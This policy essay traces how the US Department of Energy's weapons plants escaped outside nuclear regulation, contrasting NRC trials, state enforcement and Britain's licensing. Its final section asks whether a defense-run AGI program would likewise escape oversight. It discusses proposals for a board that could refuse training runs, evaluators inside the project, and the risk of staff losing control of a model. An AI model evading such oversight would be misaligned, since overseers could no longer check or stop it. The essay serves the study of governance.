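The NRC estimated that regulating the Berkeley laboratory would take about a fifth of one employee's time each year. David Michaels, an Assistant Secretary of Energy, testified that preparing for NRC regulation would cost the laboratory $80 million, mostly to dismantle old facilities. Paperiello said the NRC did not intend to force the laboratory to dismantle anything early and had no authority over accelerators. Much of the dispute concerned a disused accelerator called the Bevatron.

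The two agencies' estimates for the Savannah River basin were just as far apart. The Department expected to spend $6 million to $13 million preparing for NRC regulation and about $5 million a year after that. The NRC expected to spend about three-tenths of one employee's time a year. Both agreed that the basin was safe and that the workers who moved the fuel would not need new equipment or procedures. Much of the Department's estimate was for rewriting administrative documents, amending licenses and separating the basin's management from the rest of the site.

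The figures differed partly because the NRC counted its own staff time, while the Department counted what it thought it would have to do in response. The Department also assumed that it would keep all its existing oversight, although O'Leary's working group had expected it to cut back significantly in areas the NRC took over. Edward McGaffigan, an NRC commissioner, argued that the NRC would be a low-cost regulator if it replaced the Department's oversight, but that the country would gain little if NRC oversight were merely added to the Department's. The trials could not determine the cost because it depended on how much authority the Department was willing to give up.

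The Department had also raised legal questions, such as who would hold the license, who would insure the contractor and whether the NRC would repeat the Department's environmental studies. The NRC answered several of these on the day of the March briefing, when it issued the Department an actual license for a store in Idaho to hold fuel debris from the damaged Three Mile Island reactor. The NRC accepted the Department's environmental study, and the Department held the license and insured itself while its contractor ran the store. A fuel store is much simpler than a weapons plant, but the license showed that these legal questions could be resolved in practice.

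The agencies could not agree on a joint account of the Berkeley trial either. Rathbun said the NRC's task force could have accepted a draft from May 1998, but the Department later cut the section on the benefits of NRC regulation to one paragraph.

In July 1999 the NRC sent Congress its own report on the trials, NUREG-1708. The report concluded that the three facilities would need few changes, if any, and that the Department's cost estimates were too high, according to the NRC's *Task Force Report Says NRC Regulatory Structure Adequate for Oversight* (1999). The NRC's new chairman, Greta Dicus, wrote that the trials had revealed no significant obstacle to regulating similar non-defense facilities. But in testimony to Congress that month, the NRC warned that its staff was at its smallest in 20 years and that public safety would not improve overall if the new work distracted the agency from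 civilian plants.

### The Board's case against a regulator

While the trials were under way, Congress asked the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board what the Board's role should be if an outside regulator took over regulation of the weapons plants. In November 1998 the Board replied that no outside regulator should do so (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board 1998).

The Board mainly objected that licensing would let critics delay weapons work, as opponents had argued in 1987. It pointed to a proposed uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana whose licensing had failed after several years of hearings. The Board also argued that the NRC could in effect overrule the President and Congress on national security by denying a license, and that fines would take money from safety work the Department needed to do.

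The Board also argued that its advice was cheaper than regulation by the NRC. It had spent an average of less than $15 million a year, compared with an estimated $150 million to $200 million for the NRC, and it noted that moving two uranium enrichment plants to NRC regulation had been expensive. This comparison overstates the Board's cost advantage, because the NRC estimate covered all the Department's nuclear facilities and included writing and enforcing rules.

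The concern about delay was more serious, and the trials did not test it because the simulated regulators could not stop work. But Congress could have limited the risk by letting the President override the NRC's decisions on weapons plants for reasons of national security. As the Board noted, some environmental laws give the President a similar power over regulators.

The Board had an interest in the outcome, since O'Leary's plan would have abolished it. However, Conway had opposed an outside regulator before that plan existed, and the Board knew the weapons plants far better than the NRC did. The Board conceded that an outside regulator could reasonably have been expected to achieve improvements equivalent to its own, but argued that advice could do so with less disruption. It cited 174 individual recommendations, none of which a Secretary had rejected. That argument was stronger in 1998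 than after the rejection of a recommendation in 2019 or the refusals of access in 2026.

### Richardson's reversal

The Department's support for an external regulator faded over about a year. In January 1998 a senior OSHA official wrote that the Department "may no longer support external regulation". But that August, shortly before Bill Richardson took over as Secretary, the Department told the Board it still saw "clear benefits from external regulation" (Department of Energy, 1998). In October Richardson wrote to the Board that he understood its concerns and agreed that significant issues remained unresolved (Department of Energy, 1998).

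On February 19, 1999, Richardson told Senator John Warner and other members of Congress that the trials had not demonstrated the expected benefits and that the Department would hold no more of them. He said the trials had shown that the Department's standards, technical competence and operations were sound, but that it needed to oversee compliance better and hold managers accountable. He promised improvements, including a new safety council.

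The trials did not show a gain in safety, as Richardson said, but they took place at three volunteer facilities that were already safe and had little room to improve. They are therefore weak evidence of what a regulator would have done at Hanford or Rocky Flats. The NRC expected other benefits, such as public confidence and more consistent rules, but these are hard to measure in a short trial. One plausible practical gain was that Berkeley's radiation safety officer, who took direction from three separate parts of the Department, would have had a single regulator instead.

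The three facilities were also too few and too carefully chosen to show that the Department's operations were generally sound. Dicus, then a commissioner, thought many of its other facilities fell short of the safety level the NRC would want, and that bringing them under NRC regulation would be very costly. If she was right, outside regulation would have been more useful at the difficult sites than the trials suggested, but would also have cost more.

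Richardson announced his decision before the agencies had finished any of the three joint reports, which suggests that the change of leadership mattered more than the results. Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield, who had followed the trials as a Senate aide, said the early briefings had been encouraging and that he knew of no new information to explain the reversal. Paperiello told the commissioners that the Department's attitude had changed with its management. In July GAO testified about the Department's changing positions in *Department of Energy* (1999). Richardson's October letter suggests that the Board's objections may also have influenced him.

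The trials show at most that NRC staff could adapt their rules to some unusual government facilities. They leave open whether the NRC could have regulated classified plutonium work at the weapons plants, what that would have cost, and whether it would have delayed warhead production. Paperiello wanted the next trial to cover a whole site and suggested Oak Ridge. A trial there could have answered some of these questions if it had included the Y-12 weapons plant.

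### Later proposals for the science laboratories

Congress considered outside regulation again in 2000, when GAO testified on proposed legislation. According to a summary by the Los Alamos Study Group, GAO noted evidence that the Department's self-regulation had been weak, but also noted that the Secretary was unwilling to accept an outside regulator.

Congress later asked the Department of Energy to plan for the NRC and OSHA to take over regulation of its non-defense science laboratories. The Department acknowledged that outside regulation could have advantages but said that operational and policy concerns needed careful assessment. The NRC's *Proposed Approach for NRC Regulation of DOE's Science Laboratories* (May 2002) built on the agency's report on the trials and described how it would regulate these laboratories. Neither plan covered the weapons plants. The Berkeley laboratory, where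 the trials began, still works under the Department's directives.

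## Defense nuclear sites that answer to outside regulators

The NRC's trials did not include a weapons plant, so they could not show whether secrecy and the defense mission rule out binding outside regulation. But other outside regulators already had legal power over parts of the weapons complex. States could fine the Department over hazardous waste, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided whether the New Mexico repository met the agency's disposal standards. Britain had gone further and put its warhead factories under the same licensing law as its nuclear power stations.

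### Mercury at Oak Ridge

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge used large amounts of mercury to separate lithium for hydrogen bombs. In May 1983 the Department of Energy admitted that the plant had lost about two million pounds of it between 1950 and 1977. Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued that September in a case known as LEAF v. Hodel, after Energy Secretary Donald Hodel.

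The main federal law on hazardous waste, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, does not apply where it conflicts with the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy took this to exempt the whole weapons complex, and argued that complying would also force it to disclose secrets. While the case was pending, the Department of Justice took the narrower view that weapons plants could be exempted from particular requirements, such as any that would reveal restricted atomic data or prevent authorized work.

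In April 1984 the court ruled that the waste law applied to Y-12, which went on making weapons parts. By 1987 the Department of Energy had accepted that EPA and the states could regulate the chemicals in its waste, while it kept control of the radioactive part. In 1990 a federal court in Colorado held that wastes stored at Rocky Flats came under the same law, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1990). Tennessee also found that Y-12 was breaking state water law by dumping coal ash in a flooded quarry. In response, the plant began changing its disposal method, which the Department of Energy (1992) described in an environmental assessment.

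Secrecy was manageable here, probably because waste inspectors seldom need to know how a warhead works. The waste law also lets the President exempt a federal site in the "paramount interest of the United States". In 1995, after former workers sued over the burning of waste at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, President Clinton exempted the base, but only from disclosing classified information.

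### Fines and court orders

The states still had trouble punishing violations. Ohio spent six years trying to penalize the Department over Fernald, a uranium plant that had leaked for decades. According to EPA's summary of the case, the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that Congress had not waived the government's immunity from state fines for past violations of the waste and water laws. States could still ask a court to order a cleanup.

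Congress responded within six months with the Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992, which waived federal agencies' immunity from fines and administrative orders under hazardous waste law, but not under water law. The act also let EPA bring enforcement cases against other federal agencies.

The Department got special terms for "mixed" waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous. For three years, states generally could not fine it for storing such waste longer than the law allowed. After that, it would stay immune only while it followed a treatment plan that the state or EPA had approved and turned into a binding order. A Department paper, *Requirements and impacts of the Federal Facility Compliance Act*, predicted "significant effects" on waste operations.

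A Department official had objected to earlier bills of this kind. The official conceded that the Department was in gross noncompliance after putting production ahead of the environment for eight to ten years, but wanted one national list of priorities instead of fifty state regimes. The objection was reasonable, since a state has little reason to care whether its demands delay more urgent work elsewhere. But the states wanted fines because the Department had set its own priorities for decades.

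The largest penalties came after the 2014 accidents at the New Mexico repository. The state proposed fines of more than $54 million against the repository and Los Alamos. In a 2016 settlement, the Department instead agreed to pay for $74 million of projects in New Mexico, many of them on roads, and for regular outside reviews of its compliance. The outside reviews may have been more useful than the projects, since taxpayers bore the cost and better roads do little for safety inside a plant.

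Court orders can restrict the Department more severely. In 1993 a federal judge stopped it from bringing more used reactor fuel to its Idaho site, including fuel from warships, until it had studied the environmental effects. The Navy had to negotiate with Idaho to resume even limited shipments. In 1995 the Navy and the Department signed an agreement to remove used fuel from the state by 2035, with a penalty of $60,000 for each day they were late. The court order had delayed defense work, as opponents of regulation feared, but the two sides settled and the nuclear fleet kept operating.

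Private citizens can use these laws too. In the 1990s a local group sued Los Alamos under the Clean Air Act, which covers radioactive emissions. A judge found that the laboratory had failed to monitor most of its major stacks properly, and the settlement required independent audits. In 2024 eight groups gave notice that they would sue over the cleanup at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to one of them, the Foundation for Global Sustainability (2024).

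All these powers concern a plant's releases and waste, so outside regulators can't use them to require working sprinklers in a plutonium room.

### The repository's certification

In 1992 Congress barred the Department from opening the New Mexico repository for permanent disposal until EPA certified that the facility would meet federal standards for radioactive waste, which limit how much radioactivity may escape over 10,000 years. The Department applied in 1996, and EPA certified the repository in May 1998, with conditions. A weapons site cannot send waste there until EPA has approved its methods for checking what is in the drums. The Department must also apply for recertification every five years.

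At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, EPA has binding outside control over radioactive material from the weapons program, which the Department of Energy had long said only it could regulate. The Department had built most of the repository by the end of the 1980s but did not take the first waste until 1999. EPA's review caused part of that delay, as did lawsuits and disputes over the land.

The certification mainly concerns what happens after the repository closes. The Department remained responsible for fire protection and maintenance underground, where investigators found some of the failings in 2014. But New Mexico already had authority over the hazardous chemicals at Los Alamos, where workers packed the drum that burst, and the state did not catch the mistake beforehand either.

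### Defense work under NRC rules

In the 1990s the NRC took over safety regulation of two uranium enrichment plants, at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio. The government had built them in the 1950s to supply the weapons program, but by the 1990s they served commercial power stations. Congress leased them to a new company, the United States Enrichment Corporation, and told the NRC to set standards and certify that the plants met them.

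The Portsmouth and Paducah plants did not meet all the standards at first. The NRC let them run under a compliance plan that listed the gaps and set dates for closing them, and it took over regulation in March 1997. At Paducah, the work included strengthening process buildings against earthquakes. The Board later cited the expense of the transfer as a reason to keep the NRC away from weapons plants, but any regulator that took earthquakes seriously would have required some of that spending. Portsmouth enriched uranium until 2001 and Paducah until 2013, and each closed when it could no longer compete commercially.

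These plants had stopped doing defense work before the NRC began regulating them, so they are limited evidence about outside regulation of defense sites. Two private factories licensed by the NRC, in Erwin, Tennessee, and Lynchburg, Virginia, are better evidence. They make fuel for the Navy's reactors from highly enriched uranium, and much of the work is classified.

The Erwin plant shows that an outside regulator can stop defense nuclear work, but also that secrecy can keep the public from learning about accidents. In 2006, about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution spilled there and could have started a chain reaction. The public did not find out until 2007 because the NRC was withholding documents about the plant for security reasons. At the end of 2009, the company halted production after another safety problem and needed the NRC's agreement to restart. The NRC allowed the Navy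 fuel line to resume in March 2010, ahead of other work.

Even tritium for warheads now comes from a reactor with an NRC license. Since 2003, the Watts Bar power station in Tennessee, owned by the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, has irradiated the rods from which Savannah River extracts the gas. The NRC must approve the number of rods. Output stayed below plan for years, mainly because more tritium leaked into the cooling water than engineers had predicted. In 1987, opponents of outside regulation had treated tritium production as the clearest example of work that a regulator must not have the power to stop.

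### Britain's warhead factories

None of these American examples involves assembling warheads. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) assembles them at Burghfield and makes components at nearby Aldermaston. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) owns both sites. In June 1997 a defense minister, Lord Gilbert, told Parliament that the contractor running them had received a nuclear site license, effective July 1, and that the inspectors of civil nuclear plants would visit regularly (Hansard 1997).

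British law exempts nuclear sites that the Ministry of Defence itself controls from licensing, but it generally requires a license when a company controls the work, even if the government owns everything on the site. Most American weapons plants would need a license under that rule. The ministry has owned all of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) since 2021, but the company still holds the site licenses, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the independent body that now issues them.

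A license has 36 conditions, on matters such as maintenance, emergency planning and changes to equipment. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report for the Prime Minister, explains that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can order a shutdown and prosecute. The UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Infrastructure* adds that regulators of defense sites can prevent or stop construction until they are satisfied. ONR can issue instructions under the license without the Ministry of Defence's permission.

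The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) may not regulate the design of the weapon, because *The Atomic Weapons Establishment Act 1991 Amendment Order 1997* lifts any license condition to the extent that it affects the design of a nuclear device. The *General Agreement Between Ministry of Defence and Office for Nuclear Regulation* explains that this limit matters most from when workers bring explosives close to the nuclear material until they separate them again. That is also when an accident could be worst. ONR can still comment, apply general safety and radiation law, and investigate any accident on the site.

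An internal body, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, covers what ONR does not:

| Site or activity | Main nuclear safety regulator |
|---|---|
| AWE's sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield | ONR, alongside the ministry's regulator |
| Warhead design | The ministry's regulator |
| Naval bases under the ministry's direct control | The ministry's regulator |
| Completed reactors in submarines | The ministry's regulator |

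The ministry's regulator can recommend changes and take its concerns to senior officials, but it has no legal powers of its own. That makes it formally weaker than the American Board, whose powers come from Congress.

ONR has staff with security clearances and must protect any classified information it receives, but the ministry still withholds some information. For example, if an inspector needs to know how a warhead would react to a fire in a building, the ministry may supply the answer without the reasoning. The ministry's own regulator then assures ONR that a proper justification exists, and ONR has agreed not to ask for more. ONR also sends the ministry drafts of anything it plans to publish about the defense program, and the ministry must justify any cuts it wants.

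These terms make ONR rely on the ministry's assurances about some of the most sensitive matters. But they let inspectors assess buildings, maintenance and emergency plans without learning how to build a bomb, and ONR still publishes records of its inspections.

In August 2024, workers at Aldermaston damaged an explosive component while assembling a unit for testing. ONR (2024) found that AWE had failed to plan and control the task properly, and served a notice requiring better arrangements by August 20, 2025. This gave AWE a legal deadline from a regulator that did not need its warheads. According to UK Defence Journal's *AWE resolves safety notice over explosive handling breach*, inspectors visited regularly, watched staff use the new procedures, and closed the notice once AWE had complied. The accident posed no radiation risk, so it was a modest test of outside enforcement.

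ONR is also prosecuting the construction company Balfour Beatty over a worker's death at an AWE building site, and the company pleaded not guilty in March 2026 (ONR 2026). Problems persist at the plants despite regulation. ONR returned Aldermaston to its routine level of attention in the year to March 2025, but a February 2026 inspection of the explosives unit resulted in two amber ratings, which mean improvement is needed (ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston*, 2026).

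### Whether British production suffered

Britain has kept a nuclear-armed submarine on patrol throughout the years of licensing, despite interruptions at the plants. In 2012 AWE stopped normal work in the building where it makes enriched uranium parts after finding corroded steelwork, and ONR required repairs. Later, ONR could have refused to let the aging warhead assembly building at Burghfield keep running. Instead, according to *Britain's Nuclear Projects* by the defense think tank RUSI, it allowed work to continue for only a short period, with significant upgrades and closer monitoring.

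The replacement for that building is the best evidence that production suffered. By 2020 it was 6.3 years late, and its forecast cost had risen from £734 million to £1.8 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear-regulated sites* (2020). The auditors recognized that nuclear rules made such projects harder, but they blamed much of the trouble on the ministry, which had started building before the designs were ready and signed contracts that left it to pay for overruns (Construction Enquirer's *NAO raps MoD for starting nuclear building jobs too early*, 2020).

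Fingleton, an economist, was much more critical of the regulators. He called regulation "central" to Britain's decline as a nuclear builder and found that a single defense project could face up to six regulators. He also blamed the companies. One had decided against a faster construction method because it assumed the regulator would object. The regulator told Fingleton that nobody had asked about it.

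His task was to speed up delivery, so he was looking for delay, but he also described the industry's safety record as excellent. Outside regulation probably adds some time and expense, but large nuclear projects can overrun badly without it. In the United States, the Department's new uranium building at Y-12 has no outside nuclear regulator, yet its estimated cost has risen from $6.5 billion to more than $10 billion and it is years late.

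Fingleton recommended merging the ministry's regulator into ONR, with safeguards for secrets and for the ministry's exemptions. He did not propose returning the warhead factories to self-regulation. The government accepted the recommendation in March 2026 and promised final plans by autumn (UK government's *Building our nuclear nation*, 2026). In September the merger was still only a commitment, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). An outside assessment found that only 10 of Fingleton's 47 recommendations had made significant progress (Wangmo 2026).

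The UK government also plans to let ONR weigh national security, climate and economic growth in its decisions. That could make its rulings more sensible, or it could recreate some of the conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear energy that Congress tried to end in the US in 1974.

Britain's licensing of defense nuclear sites shows that licensing is possible despite secrecy and defense work. The British example is less useful for addressing American fears of litigation, because ONR faces fewer court challenges than Britain's environmental regulator and its licensing does not involve the kind of public hearings that opponents used against American reactors. If Congress copied the British system, it would have to decide how much of the usual right to a hearing to keep.

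### The Navy's reactors

The US Navy's reactor program is the best evidence that a defense agency can regulate itself. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, designs the reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers, trains their crews and sets their safety rules. The ships' reactors need no NRC license. Since 1955 the fleet has operated for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident that released significant radioactivity. Two of its nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, but the Navy has not attributed either loss to a reactor accident.

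Much of this record comes from the program itself, and much of its work is secret. But GAO, which had often criticized the weapons plants, found no significant deficiencies when it reviewed the program's laboratories and training sites in 1991. A serious release in a foreign port would also have been hard to hide.

In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks on the reactor's water and falsified the records, and it removed the captain. The program accepts some outside oversight. It buys its fuel from NRC-licensed factories and has to keep its agreement with Idaho. It also asks the NRC and its advisory committee to examine new reactor designs, but outsiders can only advise on the reactors themselves.

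Supporters often credit the director's long tenure. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the program for more than three decades, and since 1982 his successors have had eight-year terms. A director who puts off maintenance is therefore likely to still be in charge when the equipment fails. By contrast, the Department had three Secretaries in just over two years, between announcing outside regulation and abandoning it.

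The director must also have a technical background in naval reactors, and has a large staff of engineers who can challenge the contractors. The law sets no similar requirement for a Secretary of Energy, and in the 1980s the Department often lacked the expertise to question its contractors.

The Navy also has a much simpler technical job. It runs several designs of the same basic type, the pressurized-water reactor, so a lesson from one ship usually applies to others. The weapons plants do such varied work that a fix for a glovebox at Los Alamos may be useless at Hanford.

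The Navy and the weapons plants also have different incentives. Navy crews sleep close to the reactor, and one bad accident could close ports around the world to nuclear ships, so the Navy cannot do its job for long without safe reactors. Neglect at a weapons plant can go unnoticed for much longer. The Navy also divides authority between fleet commanders, who want ships at sea, and a director who sets reactor standards but does not command the ships. At NNSA, the same person is responsible for delivering warheads and for deciding whether to penalize the contractors that make them.

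Weapons facilities can adopt some of the Navy's habits. Secretary Watkins, who had served in nuclear submarines, helped bring them to the K-reactor's operators. But a reactor is the part of the weapons complex most like a ship's engine room, and the Board was checking the operators' work.

Congress could give the head of NNSA an eight-year term, require technical experience and move enforcement to someone with no production targets, but it could not make the plants' work uniform or have their managers' families live next to the waste tanks. Naval Reactors has had nearly all its advantages since its early years, so no one can judge from its record how well self-regulation would work with only some of them.

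## Whether a defense-run AGI program would escape regulation in the same way

As far as the public knows, the US government has no program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the most advanced models. But in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). If the national security agencies ran such a program, the agency that needed the results might also decide whether the work was safe, as happened at the weapons plants.

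### The argument and its premises

The fear that a defense program would escape regulation rests on five premises:

1. Congress gives commercial AI a civilian regulator.
2. The law exempts a defense program, or leaves the agency that runs it to regulate it.
3. Presidents and Congress judge that agency mainly on speed.
4. Secrecy keeps outsiders from learning about problems and objecting.
5. If Congress later adds a safety board, the board can only advise.

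If all five hold, only the President and Congress could stop the program from outside from training a dangerous model (running the long computation that produces it) or using it. The exemption matters most, because a regulator with legal powers could stop an unsafe project even if it was secret and rushed. The argument would hold even without a civilian regulator, since the defense program would still be unregulated, but in the nuclear case the civilian system drew critics away from the weapons plants.

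The nuclear record supports the premise that a defense-run AGI program would be exempt from regulation, but the reason the weapons plants stayed exempt may not apply to AI. They stayed exempt mostly through inertia, in an industry that the government had owned before private companies entered it. In AI, private companies came first, so if Congress regulates them before a defense program starts, inertia would favor keeping the rules, and someone would have to argue for lifting them.

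The record offers stronger evidence about the pressure to move quickly. Fernald's managers put production ahead of safety, and the head of NNSA still calls the agency "a production organization". An AGI program might be under even more pressure, because its purpose would be to build AGI before China does. But an AI agency would also fail at its job if a rival stole its model or its staff lost control of the model. The Navy's reactor program suggests that a defense agency can be careful when an accident would stop it from doing its work. The history of the weapons plants can't settle how an AI agency would balance these pressures, because that depends on AI itself.

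Secrecy hid much at the weapons plants, including a critical safety study that stayed out of public view for 21 years, but people outside could still measure the uranium dust and contaminated groundwater that left the plants. A dangerous model inside a data center might leave no such trace. However, many AI researchers have worked at companies where people argue about safety in public, and some of them might speak up even in a classified program.

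The premise about an advisory board has the least support, because it rests on one decision by one country. Congress had bills before it in 1987 to create a real regulator, but chose something weaker. Britain licenses its warhead factories even though it has similar secrets to protect.

### Who the AI rules cover

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, a civilian regulator, has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and require corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). But the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who runs them. The drafters had a legal reason for this exclusion as well as a political one, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member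 countries.

The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion fairly narrow. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and to an army, the act still covers the civilian use. The act also covers a military system that moves into civilian use, but it would not cover a secret program that never sold anything.

The United States has also treated defense separately. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to notify the government of plans for the largest training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A separate memorandum in October 2024 set rules for military and intelligence uses of AI, and largely left those agencies to apply the rules to themselves.

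California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). States generally can't enforce such laws against a federal agency unless Congress lets them, as Ohio found when it tried to fine the Department of Energy over Fernald.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House task force on frontier AI has set a December 31 deadline for developers to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters named six companies that had agreed to do so, and no government laboratory was among them.

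The Director of National Intelligence leads the task force, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). This weakens one argument for exempting a defense program, that the people overseeing AI companies couldn't be trusted with its secrets. But the Director heads the intelligence agencies, and so would hardly be an outside regulator of a program they ran.

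Three proposals in Congress would go further than the accord. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to explicitly exempting the government, at least in its July 2026 text.

That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It has no section exempting government developers, but its definition of "catastrophic risk" leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order only against an imminent catastrophic risk. Such orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).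 The definition could therefore put a lawful government program beyond the reach of such an order.

The bill's financial thresholds might also exempt a government laboratory. A developer would need a licensed outside body to keep checking its safety measures only if, over three years, it took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A laboratory that is funded by appropriations and sells nothing might never meet the revenue threshold, however much it spent.

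It is less clear whether the exclusion would cover a contractor. If a company trained a model for the Pentagon, its lawyers could argue that this was federal activity. But the bill would also require developers to report thefts of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and any loss of control over a model. Those duties don't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, so a contractor might still have to report such incidents to a civilian regulator. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws, and the exclusion could change too.

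Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A defense program might never release its models, so the rule could fail to cover it even without an exemption. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026) calls for independent monitors inside AI companies and warns against leaving private technology companies to regulate themselves.

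The SAFE AI Act would suit a secret program best, because government evaluators would test models before a developer used them internally. But its sponsors have presented it as a law for companies. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The same principle would apply to a government agency, but neither the announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills mentions an agency as a developer.

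| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Likely effect on a defense-run program |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Excludes systems used only for defense or national security |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Rests on promises by companies |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | Leaves lawful federal activity out of "catastrophic risk" |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Could miss models that the government never releases |
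| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Unclear; the sponsors speak of companies |

A law that doesn't mention federal developers would probably be hard to enforce against them. Congress had to pass a law in 1992 before states could fine the Department of Energy over hazardous waste. A regulator in the Commerce Department would need a similar law before it could order the Pentagon to stop a training run. Even then, the dispute would be between two Cabinet secretaries, and the President could side with either one.

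The bills therefore give some support to the fear of an exemption, but so far it rests on a few phrases in drafts. Those phrases would be much easier to change than the divide in nuclear law, which had stood for twenty years by 1974.

### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a government AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It combines the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The order made the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying out the mission and gave the President's science adviser general leadership of it across agencies. Darío Gil, the Department's under secretary for science, runs the mission.

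The mission's stated goal is to speed up science, and the order does not call for building AGI. But its aims also include national security, and the Department's weapons laboratories take part.

No outside AI regulator oversees the Genesis Mission. Congress, GAO and the Department of Energy's inspector general can investigate it, as they can other federal programs. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could look into the Mission only where it affected a defense nuclear facility, for instance if a plant used one of the Mission's models to help write a safety analysis.

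Some proposals would also give the Department of Energy a role in overseeing other people's AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department run a new testing program for advanced AI and, within 360 days, recommend a permanent system of oversight. MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, writes in its commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that even nationalization is an option under the bill.

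The Department is in some ways a sensible choice for this work because it has the computers and many people with clearances. But it would be judging other developers' models while building its own. If the government then took over AGI development and gave it to the Department, the Secretary could become "operator and regulator" a second time.

### A board that could refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but asks how to make such a project safer if it does. The paper makes seven proposals, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. One is a civilian-led oversight board with membership modeled on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

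The AGI board's powers would be very different. Congress would authorize it to approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new scale of computing power and the use of a model inside the project for particular kinds of research. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this authority to the NRC's.

The project's engineers would have to stop before and after the main stage of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint they would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step was safe enough. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

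The weapons plants keep running when the existing Board lacks a quorum, but the AGI project would have to wait if its board couldn't vote. A President in a hurry would therefore have a reason to fill vacant seats. The President could still choose people who were likely to approve the project, and could probably remove members who refused.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run if they suspected extreme and imminent danger. At Savannah River in 1988, by contrast, the safety team that wanted to shut down the P-reactor gave way to others in the Department. Because someone could use the power to halt a run for sabotage, the paper suggests requiring senior approval for any pause of more than an hour. The board would have the final say on whether to resume.

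The biggest difficulty is that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that pauses are likely. Opponents of a nuclear regulator feared similar delays in 1987. If intelligence reports showed China pressing ahead during a pause in AGI development, a President would be under great pressure to bypass the board. Congress would need to decide beforehand whether the President could overrule the board, and what the President would have to tell Congress.

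To reduce this conflict, the paper limits the board to technical safety and leaves strategy to others. It acknowledges that the two are hard to separate, because worry about a rival could affect how much risk the members accept, even if they don't mean it to.

Finding members could also be hard. Nuclear safety was an established profession by 1988, but people who study AI disagree about what the main dangers are and how likely they are. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. The paper suggests recruiting from the government's AI testing office and from nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates companies' models. This pool is small, and a government project would want to hire from it too.

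### From plutonium to models

Most of the Board's existing powers have a rough equivalent in an AGI program:

| The Board's power | AI equivalent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Access to plants, staff and information | Access to data centers, training records, test results and the models themselves | Anyone who can copy a model can also leak it |
| Resident inspectors | Evaluators who work inside the project | They can't see a model's abilities by walking around a building |
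| Review of safety standards | Review of the limits that would trigger a pause | AI has no agreed measure of danger comparable to a radiation dose |
| Review of a plant's design before construction | Review of the plan for a training run | Developers can't reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do |
| Reports on demand | Reports at set intervals and at each large increase in computing power | The reports depend on tests that are still crude |
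| Formal recommendations with a public reply | Published advice on training or using a model | Much of the reply might be secret, and it could come too late |
| Emergency advice to the President | The same | The law sets the President no deadline, and an AI emergency might last hours |

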